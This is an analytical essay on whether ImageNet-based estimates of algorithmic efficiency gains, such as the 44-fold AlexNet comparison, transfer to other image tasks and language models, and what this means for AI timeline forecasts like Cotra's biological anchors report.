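A flat slope shows that accuracy gains on ImageNet do not carry over to the other data. Efficiency gains still might, because a newer network may match an older one's accuracy there with much less compute.

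EfficientNet-b0 is more accurate than the older ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but not on images of cassava leaf disease. It scores 77.7% against 76.1% on ImageNet, and 87.63% against 87.75% on the cassava images.

EfficientNet-b0 needs roughly a tenth of ResNet-50's compute per image. Both networks trained on the same 17,118 leaf pictures for 30 epochs, so fine-tuning EfficientNet-b0 also took about a tenth of the compute. It scored slightly lower, but the difference is well within the sampling error of about half a point on each score.

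The saving is harder to state if the two networks must have exactly equal scores. Let δ be the newer network's shortfall on the new task, β the slope there, and r the factor by which compute grows for each extra point of ImageNet accuracy. Then

saving at exactly equal scores = saving at nearly equal scores ÷ r^(δ / β)

With δ = 0.12 and β = 0.02, EfficientNet would need six more points on ImageNet to make up the 0.12 points it trails by on cassava leaves. At the 29% more compute per point calculated for MobileNet, its compute would rise 4.6-fold and the tenfold saving would shrink to about twofold. If it had been 0.12 points ahead, the same formula would give a 46-fold saving. On a plateau, a difference that could easily be chance changes the saving from twofold to 46-fold, so it only makes sense to compare accuracies with some tolerance.

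The saving also depends on which older network is used for comparison. VGG-16 needs 39 times as much arithmetic per image as EfficientNet-b0, but it scored 0.8 points higher on cassava leaves, and the smaller VGG-13 had the highest score of all 19 networks, at 88.99%. Someone who needed the extra accuracy would save nothing by using EfficientNet-b0.

The problem is more serious on camera-trap images, where EfficientNet-b0 trails ResNet-50 by 2.9 points and VGG-16 by 4.9. EfficientNet-b4, a larger version that scores 83.4% on ImageNet, reached only 73.5%, which is still below both. Neither EfficientNet in the study therefore offers a saving at VGG-16's level of accuracy on this task. The test set has about 15,000 images, so gaps of several points are too large to be due to chance. EfficientNet-b0 also scores lower than ResNet-50 on eye disease, melanoma and satellite images, though by less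 than a point, and 2.2 points higher on proteins. These results are consistent with EfficientNet's design suiting ImageNet slightly better than other data.

AlexNet's scores are much easier to match. All 14 networks above 70% accuracy on ImageNet beat AlexNet on all six tasks, and so did ShuffleNet V2. ShuffleNet V2 needs 5.5 times less arithmetic per image than AlexNet, so it could train for nearly 500 epochs with the compute AlexNet uses for 90. SqueezeNet beat AlexNet on five tasks but scored 2.1 points lower on melanoma.

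This supports a saving at AlexNet's level but doesn't confirm how large the saving is. Fine-tuning on cassava leaves processes only about 0.4% as many images as a 90-epoch ImageNet run, so pretraining accounts for nearly all the training compute. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned only fully trained networks, so their results can't be used to calculate a factor comparable to 44. That would require stopping ImageNet training at different epochs, fine-tuning each version, and finding the earliest one that matched AlexNet on the new task.

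### A task on which better classifiers do worse

Early stopping has a surprising effect on perceptual similarity, the task of judging which of two altered pictures looks more like the original. Developers of image-generating software judge similarity by measuring how differently a trained classifier responds to two pictures.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, compared networks' choices with those of human raters. If four of five raters choose the first picture, a network scores 0.8 for choosing it too and 0.2 for choosing the other. On a scale of 0 to 100, an untrained network averaged 64.3 and people scored 73.9. A network that always matched the majority would score only about 80, because the raters often disagreed.

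Scores rose with ImageNet accuracy only up to a point. The best scores came from networks with 20% to 40% accuracy on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 pixels a side. AlexNet scored 68.9, higher than all the standard modern networks. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy on the small pictures, scored 68.5, and EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3%, scored 67.2. Some shallow ResNets whose training was stopped within five epochs reached 70.2, matching networks trained directly on human judgments. Kumar and colleagues could not identify the cause. They found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortion and its score, which counts against the natural guess that better classifiers score lower because they learn to ignore small distortions.

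A modern design can therefore match AlexNet's score after a few epochs of training, while the fully trained version does not. The result has limited bearing on external validity, because nobody retrained the networks for this task. It does show that partly and fully trained networks can differ in more than accuracy, which matters for the 44-fold estimate because it is based on four epochs of EfficientNet training.

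### Why the studies disagree

Fang and colleagues attribute their result mainly to where the pictures came from. All 12 datasets in the Kornblith study came from the web, as did ImageNet and ImageNot. The six practical datasets that Fang and colleagues used did not, and they are further from ImageNet on average by a standard measure of distance between image collections. When Fang and colleagues applied their own fine-tuning procedure to CIFAR-10, one of the original 12, they again found a strong correlation, so the procedure isn't the cause of their result.

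But the source of the images can't be the full explanation. The protein pictures are the furthest from ImageNet, yet they have the steepest slope. In Tuggener and colleagues' study, the designs ranked almost exactly the same on photographs of museum insects as on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10, whose images came from the web.

Pretraining explains even less of the disagreement between the two transfer studies, since both started with ImageNet-trained networks and fine-tuned them. It does help explain some of the weakest correlations. When Tuggener and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead of random ones, the correlations rose most on the datasets where pretraining reduced errors most. Part of the agreement seen with pretrained networks comes from their shared ImageNet training, so it is weaker evidence about the designs. But ImageNot shows that strong agreement is possible without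 pretraining.

The range of accuracies accounts for more. Across all 19 networks in the practical study, ImageNet accuracy explains between 34% and 74% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. Among networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%, it explains at most 19%. Large early improvements, such as the one from AlexNet to ResNet-50, carried over to every task, but later improvements mostly didn't. The 500 random designs also lack the large differences in compute that separate many historical networks. This may be why their rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differed so much, while Salaudeen and Hardt found that the well-known networks they tested kept the same order on both, apart from near-ties.

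Range can't explain the ImageNot result, though. Without AlexNet and VGG-19, the other seven networks still finished in the same order as on ImageNet, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 tries. Like ImageNet, ImageNot has 1,000 classes and about a million images, while the practical datasets have between 2 and 28 classes and at most about 46,000 training images. Fang and colleagues doubt that the number of classes matters, because CIFAR-10 has only ten and still correlates strongly with ImageNet in their tests. But their networks were pretrained on 1,000 classes, whereas Tuggener and colleagues changed the number of classes directly and trained from scratch.

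The newest ImageNet designs probably help most on large datasets with many classes, while smaller practical tasks probably benefit mainly from the earlier improvements. Fang and colleagues also found that, on four of their six tasks, a network's average score on the other five predicted its rank better than ImageNet accuracy did. For camera traps, the rank correlation was 0.93 with that average and 0.58 with ImageNet accuracy. Some networks therefore seem to be better in general, which ImageNet accuracy only partly measures.

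## What follows for estimates of algorithmic progress?

Fitting to ImageNet probably changes the estimated rate of algorithmic progress very little. The rate depends on the logarithm of the efficiency factor, so losing a fifth of the 44-fold gain would lengthen the doubling time by only about a month. The doubling times from two analyses of the same benchmark differ by far more. The best-known forecast to use the ImageNet figure reduced it heavily, partly because researchers optimise directly for such benchmarks, and the resulting estimate of progress was too low.

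### A rate from published results

Hernandez and Brown measured compute by training networks themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu instead collected published ImageNet accuracies, estimated the compute behind each one, and fitted an equation that predicts top-1 accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year. They took at most three models from each paper and left out re-implementations of older models. They also left out models found by architecture search, which rules out EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold estimate.

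Apart from random error, their equation is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Because the equation multiplies two terms, a shortage of either input limits accuracy. With a fixed number of images, accuracy cannot exceed σ(D), however much compute is used.

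The fitted values for compute are α₁ = 0.889, α_year = 0.159 and α_compute = 0.154, and those for data are β₁ = 1.783, β_year = 0.019 and β_data = 0.063. For AlexNet, the equation gives 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%. This is reasonable, since versions of AlexNet score between 56% and 63%.

The halving time follows from the two α coefficients. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107 to C, and each year of better algorithms adds 0.159. Better algorithms therefore add as much as one doubling of compute in 0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8.1 months. The published figure of 8.95 months is an average over 100 refits to random resamples of the models, and the 95% interval is 3.55 to 25.40 months.

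The interval is wide partly because the dataset is small. Erdil and Besiroglu report that very different sets of coefficients often fit the data almost equally well. Newer models also tend to use more compute, which probably makes the effects of time and compute hard to separate. The equation assumes a constant rate of improvement, but Erdil and Besiroglu warn against concluding that the real rate was constant.

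### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu also used their equation to show how the halving time depends on the target. The last column below is recalculated from their rounded coefficients, for the ten years from 2012 and a training set the size of ImageNet.

| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Published halving time (months) | Recalculated (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.4 |
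| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 5.2 |
| 88% | 0.67 | Undefined |

The recalculation closely matches the first four rows but not the fifth. With ImageNet's number of images, the ceiling σ(D) is 85.6% in 2012 and 87.8% in 2022, so under the equation no amount of compute can reach 88% until about 2023. When a target first becomes reachable, the compute it needs falls from infinity to a finite amount, which looks like extremely fast progress. The 0.67 months is probably a product of this ceiling and a poor measure of how quickly researchers were improving their methods.

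All the variation in the table comes from β_year, the coefficient that lets the ceiling rise over time. If β_year were zero, every target within reach would have the same halving time of 8.1 months. Its 95% interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the claim that the rate varies tenfold with the target has weak support. For targets between 60% and 84%, the published halving times differ by only a factor of 1.4.

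Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time of nine months, while Hernandez and Brown found 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, but their own halving time for an easy target is 7.7 months, which weakens that explanation. Their other explanation is that their method captures improvements in software libraries that re-implementations hide. Chance could account for the whole gap, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

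How closely a network fits ImageNet's labels matters most near the accuracy ceiling, because the equation converts each point there into a great deal of compute. With 2012 methods, going from 60% to 61% takes 1.4 times as much compute, going from 80% to 81% takes 3.9 times as much, and going from 84% to 85% takes about 600 times as much, although the last figure is very sensitive to where the ceiling lies. If a newer network gained one of these points by learning the labellers' habits, the equation would count it as a compute saving of the same factor. The problem is worse still at 88%, which Volkov and colleagues estimate is about the highest score possible without matching wrong labels.

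The nine-month estimate is less sensitive to label fit because it draws on models at every level of accuracy. The highest-scoring models also used the most compute and data, so label fit would raise α_compute and β_data as well as α_year. The halving time depends on the ratio of α_compute to α_year. If label fit had inflated α_year by a tenth without affecting α_compute, correcting for it would lengthen the halving time from 8.1 months to 8.9.

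Erdil and Besiroglu's breakdown of the accuracy gains supports the same conclusion. They estimated each cause's share by averaging over every order in which the changes could have happened. Algorithms account for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but only 31% of the improvement from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, a much larger network trained on far more images. Compute and data account for most of the improvement in this second range, where labels matter most.

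### How much benchmark fit would change the rate

If efficiency improves by a factor F over 84 months, its doubling time in months is

84 / log₂(F)

A 44-fold gain gives an efficiency doubling time of 15.4 months, slightly less than the published 16. The other rows below illustrate possible effects of fit to ImageNet and are not estimates of its actual effect.

| Assumption | Factor that carries over | Doubling time (months) | Gain per year |
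|---|---|---|---|
| The whole gain is general | 44 | 15.4 | 72% |
| A fifth is lost, as for MobileNet on ImageNet-V2 | 35 | 16.4 | 66% |
| Half is lost | 22 | 18.8 | 56% |
| Half of the logarithm is lost | 6.6 | 31 | 31% |

The last row rests on a much stronger assumption than the one above it. Every doubling of efficiency on ImageNet is assumed to improve efficiency elsewhere by only a factor of 1.4, so half of each improvement since 2012, measured in doublings, helps with ImageNet alone. The tests on new photographs don't suggest anything close to this at AlexNet's level of accuracy. Some practical tasks, such as identifying animals in camera-trap pictures, show larger losses, but mainly for networks well above that level.

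The smaller losses change the estimate little compared with the other uncertainties. If AlexNet's training had stopped at epoch 62, the factor would have been 30 instead of 44 and the doubling time 17.1 months, a bigger change than in the MobileNet example. Erdil and Besiroglu's doubling time of nine months would produce a 670-fold gain over 84 months, 15 times what Hernandez and Brown measured. The slow end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval would produce a tenfold gain. Halving the factor of 44 would still leave a rate inside that interval, and only the last row of the table falls outside it.

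### ImageNet figures in forecasts

Hernandez and Brown were the first to apply their result beyond image classification. The largest AI training runs used about 300,000 times as much compute in 2018 as in 2012, and the best efficiency factor by 2018 was ShuffleNet's 25. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, which they define as the increase in compute needed to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 methods, with larger models and more data but no new ideas.

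Hernandez and Brown multiply the 25-fold efficiency gain by the growth in training compute. This applies a figure from image classification to very different systems, since the largest training runs were for language and for games such as Go. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest. The possibility that some of the efficiency gain is specific to ImageNet is a small concern here, because the factor of 25 contributes only a fifth of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Halving it would still leave a 3.75-million-fold increase.

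The figure had more influence through the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world profoundly. Cotra guessed how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then reduced the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms. Her median date was about 2050.

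Her main source for the yearly reduction was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. She also considered a 13-month halving time for linear programming, a standard type of optimisation problem, and a second-hand summary of an older study of six fields, which gave 13 to 36 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, reprints her reasons for assuming slower progress. She argued that image classification and linear programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks that large groups of researchers can optimise directly. Nobody had trained a transformative AI system, so researchers would have to optimise proxies instead. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

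Cotra's report used halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the biological comparison, and capped the total improvement by the year 2100 at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. Astral Codex Ten summarises the rate as about 30% a year, or halving every 32 months, which is almost exactly the last row of the table above. In effect, Cotra had already discarded half the logarithm of the ImageNet gain, far more than the tests on new photographs would justify. But she was asking about a much bigger step than the one from old photographs to new ones. She also said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. *Draft report on AI timelines*, her post announcing the report, described its numerical estimates as "very much in flux".

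The rate she assumed now looks too slow. Astral Codex Ten compares it with a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms made training three times as efficient each year, halving the compute needed every 7.6 months. Using the ImageNet rate without a discount would have closed only about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Her reasoning about benchmarks could still be right, because the later estimate also comes from existing AI systems rather than the transformative one she was trying to predict.

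Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that AlexNet-level accuracy was an easy target, and that research had shown measured progress to be ten times faster on hard ones. This matches what Erdil and Besiroglu say about their table, but the tenfold difference depends on the 88% row. A simpler explanation is that algorithms improved at different speeds in different fields. Hernandez and Brown had already found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years, a doubling time of six months.

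Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, including experts and forecasters with strong records, answered questions about existential risk. One question was how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. Hadshar converted the answers into a doubling time and put it into Cotra's model. Adding a rough slowdown of the kind Cotra had applied made little difference to the model's output.

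One forecast extended the 44-fold trend, which gives a 382-fold gain by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030. How much fitting to ImageNet would reduce these projections depends on whether the loss happens once or repeats. If networks fitted ImageNet once, early on, and lost half their saving on other data, the general gain by 2030 would be about 4,900-fold. If half were lost in every seven-year period, it would be about 1,800-fold.

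Another forecaster pointed out that OpenAI's public efficiency ranking seemed to have received no submissions. When researchers lose interest in a benchmark, they stop improving on it, and its trend may then understate progress elsewhere. Fitting methods to a benchmark makes its trend overstate that progress instead, and a long series could contain both errors.

Later forecasting models kept the idea of effective compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE both estimated the compute needed for human-level AI using Cotra's method, then added the effect of AI speeding up research. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, algorithmic progress is one of four inputs that users can change, so they can lower it to account for gains that come from fitting the benchmark and see how the forecast date changes.

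### Estimates from language models

Current estimates of algorithmic progress mostly come from language models, so they use the methods of the ImageNet estimates but not ImageNet's images or labels. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach that Erdil and Besiroglu used for images. It analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on two collections of Wikipedia articles and the older Penn Treebank collection. The score is the text-prediction loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next.

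In their equation, a model's loss depends on its number of parameters N (the adjustable weights) and the amount of training text D:

loss = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff and D_eff are the effective values, which grow exponentially with the year even if the real ones stay fixed. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of the two effective quantities add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In terms of doubling times,

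1 / T_compute = 1 / T_parameters + 1 / T_data

If, to use invented values, the doubling time were 20 months for parameters and 15 for data, effective compute would double every 8.6 months. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a median doubling time of 8.4 months, which they summarise as about eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14.

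Text-prediction loss avoids some of the problems with ImageNet accuracy. The correct answer is the next piece of text, so no crowd worker has to choose between "strawberry" and "apple". But training on articles similar to the test articles would still lower a model's loss more on the test than on other writing, and the way a model splits text into units can also affect its score. Ho and colleagues varied this splitting and several other choices and got broadly the same rate of algorithmic progress.

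A low loss also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. The estimate covers only pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text. It leaves out later improvements, such as fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason in steps, which can considerably raise performance on programming and mathematics.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reduces the dependence on any one test by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Tuning to a single benchmark should affect this scale less, but tuning to the general style of benchmark questions could still raise many scores at once. ImageNet-V2 similarly could not rule out inflation shared by every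 network.

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems by changing only the algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took this approach and found that the rate of progress still depended on which older algorithm was used for comparison. Removing the effect of benchmark fit would therefore not leave a single rate that applied everywhere.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months for language models. These figures come from different kinds of evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The 8-month figure is the text-prediction result. The 6-month figure is based on a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. The 7.5-month figure comes from the prices of openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

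MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster rate. For each level of a composite benchmark score, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them and fits a trend to their compute. On a weighted average of these trends, the compute needed falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude per year, halving every two months.

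Benchmark-specific tuning is a more serious possibility here than in the text-prediction study, because developers can train a small model directly on the kinds of task in such an index. A small model can also learn from a larger model's outputs, and its training compute would not include the compute used to produce the larger model. Still, tuning would have to account for a 20-fold gain every year to explain the whole difference between 60-fold and threefold a year. No published study seems to have measured how much of any of these language-model rates comes from tuning to the benchmarks.

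How much a given amount of tuning matters also depends on the length of the record. Suppose that tuning has inflated the total gain over P months by a factor k, and that the measured halving time is T. The corrected halving time is

P / (P/T − log₂ k)

For k = 2, the text-prediction result rises from 8 months to 8.5 over about 132 months of data, and the ImageNet result rises from 15.4 to 18.8 over 84 months. A 60-fold gain measured over a single year would rise from 2.0 months to 2.4. The proportional correction is smallest for the text-prediction result because its total gain is by far the largest. But if tuning grows steadily along with the real gains, as in the half-logarithm example, a longer record doesn't reduce the proportional correction.

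### Do ImageNet figures overstate or understate progress?

Estimates of algorithmic progress may be too high partly because of which problems researchers choose to measure. Hernandez and Brown say that all their tasks had attracted heavy investment and that people already agreed there had been large progress on them. They think similar tasks would probably show similar rates, but that gains could be small on others, such as some kinds of reasoning. They also cite the older study of six fields, whose author called her own estimates optimistic because problems with good measures are likely to improve faster than others.

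Evidence from the rest of computer science makes this selection effect plausible. Sherry and Thompson, in a 2021 survey that Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, found that about half of all families of algorithms had improved little or not at all. Those that improved usually kept pace with Moore's law or beat it, at least for moderately large problems. An estimate based only on the families that improved could be accurate for them but would overstate progress in general. The flat results on practical image datasets suggest the same risk within computer vision.

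The factor of 44 may also be too low, because it leaves out the compute that AlexNet saved over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown argue that every new capability involves a similar uncounted saving. As a thought experiment, they suggest that a scaled-up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play video games, could easily have needed a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Nobody can measure such a saving directly if the older method would need too much compute to run.

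Measuring efficiency at AlexNet's level of accuracy may also miss methods that help only at large scale. As Erdil and Besiroglu explain, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem can still be slower on small problems. Similarly, a network design that looks inefficient at AlexNet's accuracy may be the best choice for a training run thousands of times larger. Hernandez and Brown's count of operations also leaves out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and fuller use of processors, which make training cheaper without reducing the number of operations.

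The estimate omits new capabilities, which could easily matter more than fit to ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown suggest that new capabilities might represent a hundredfold gain in efficiency or more. If one such gain belonged in the seven-year total, the factor would rise from 44 to 4,400 and the doubling time would be 6.9 months. Even with the harshest discount in the table, which reduces the factor of 44 to 6.6, the total would be about 660 and the doubling time nine months. The hundredfold figure has far less evidence behind it than the factor of 44, so it is a reason to treat the ImageNet rate as uncertain, not to replace it with a faster one.

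The right correction also depends on the forecast. A hospital estimating how much cheaper it has become to train a good classifier for eye scans should worry that newer designs may be fitted to ImageNet and save less on eye scans. The compute it would have taken to match AlexNet with 2011 methods is irrelevant to the hospital's costs. For a forecast of the most capable AI systems, the omitted capabilities probably matter more.
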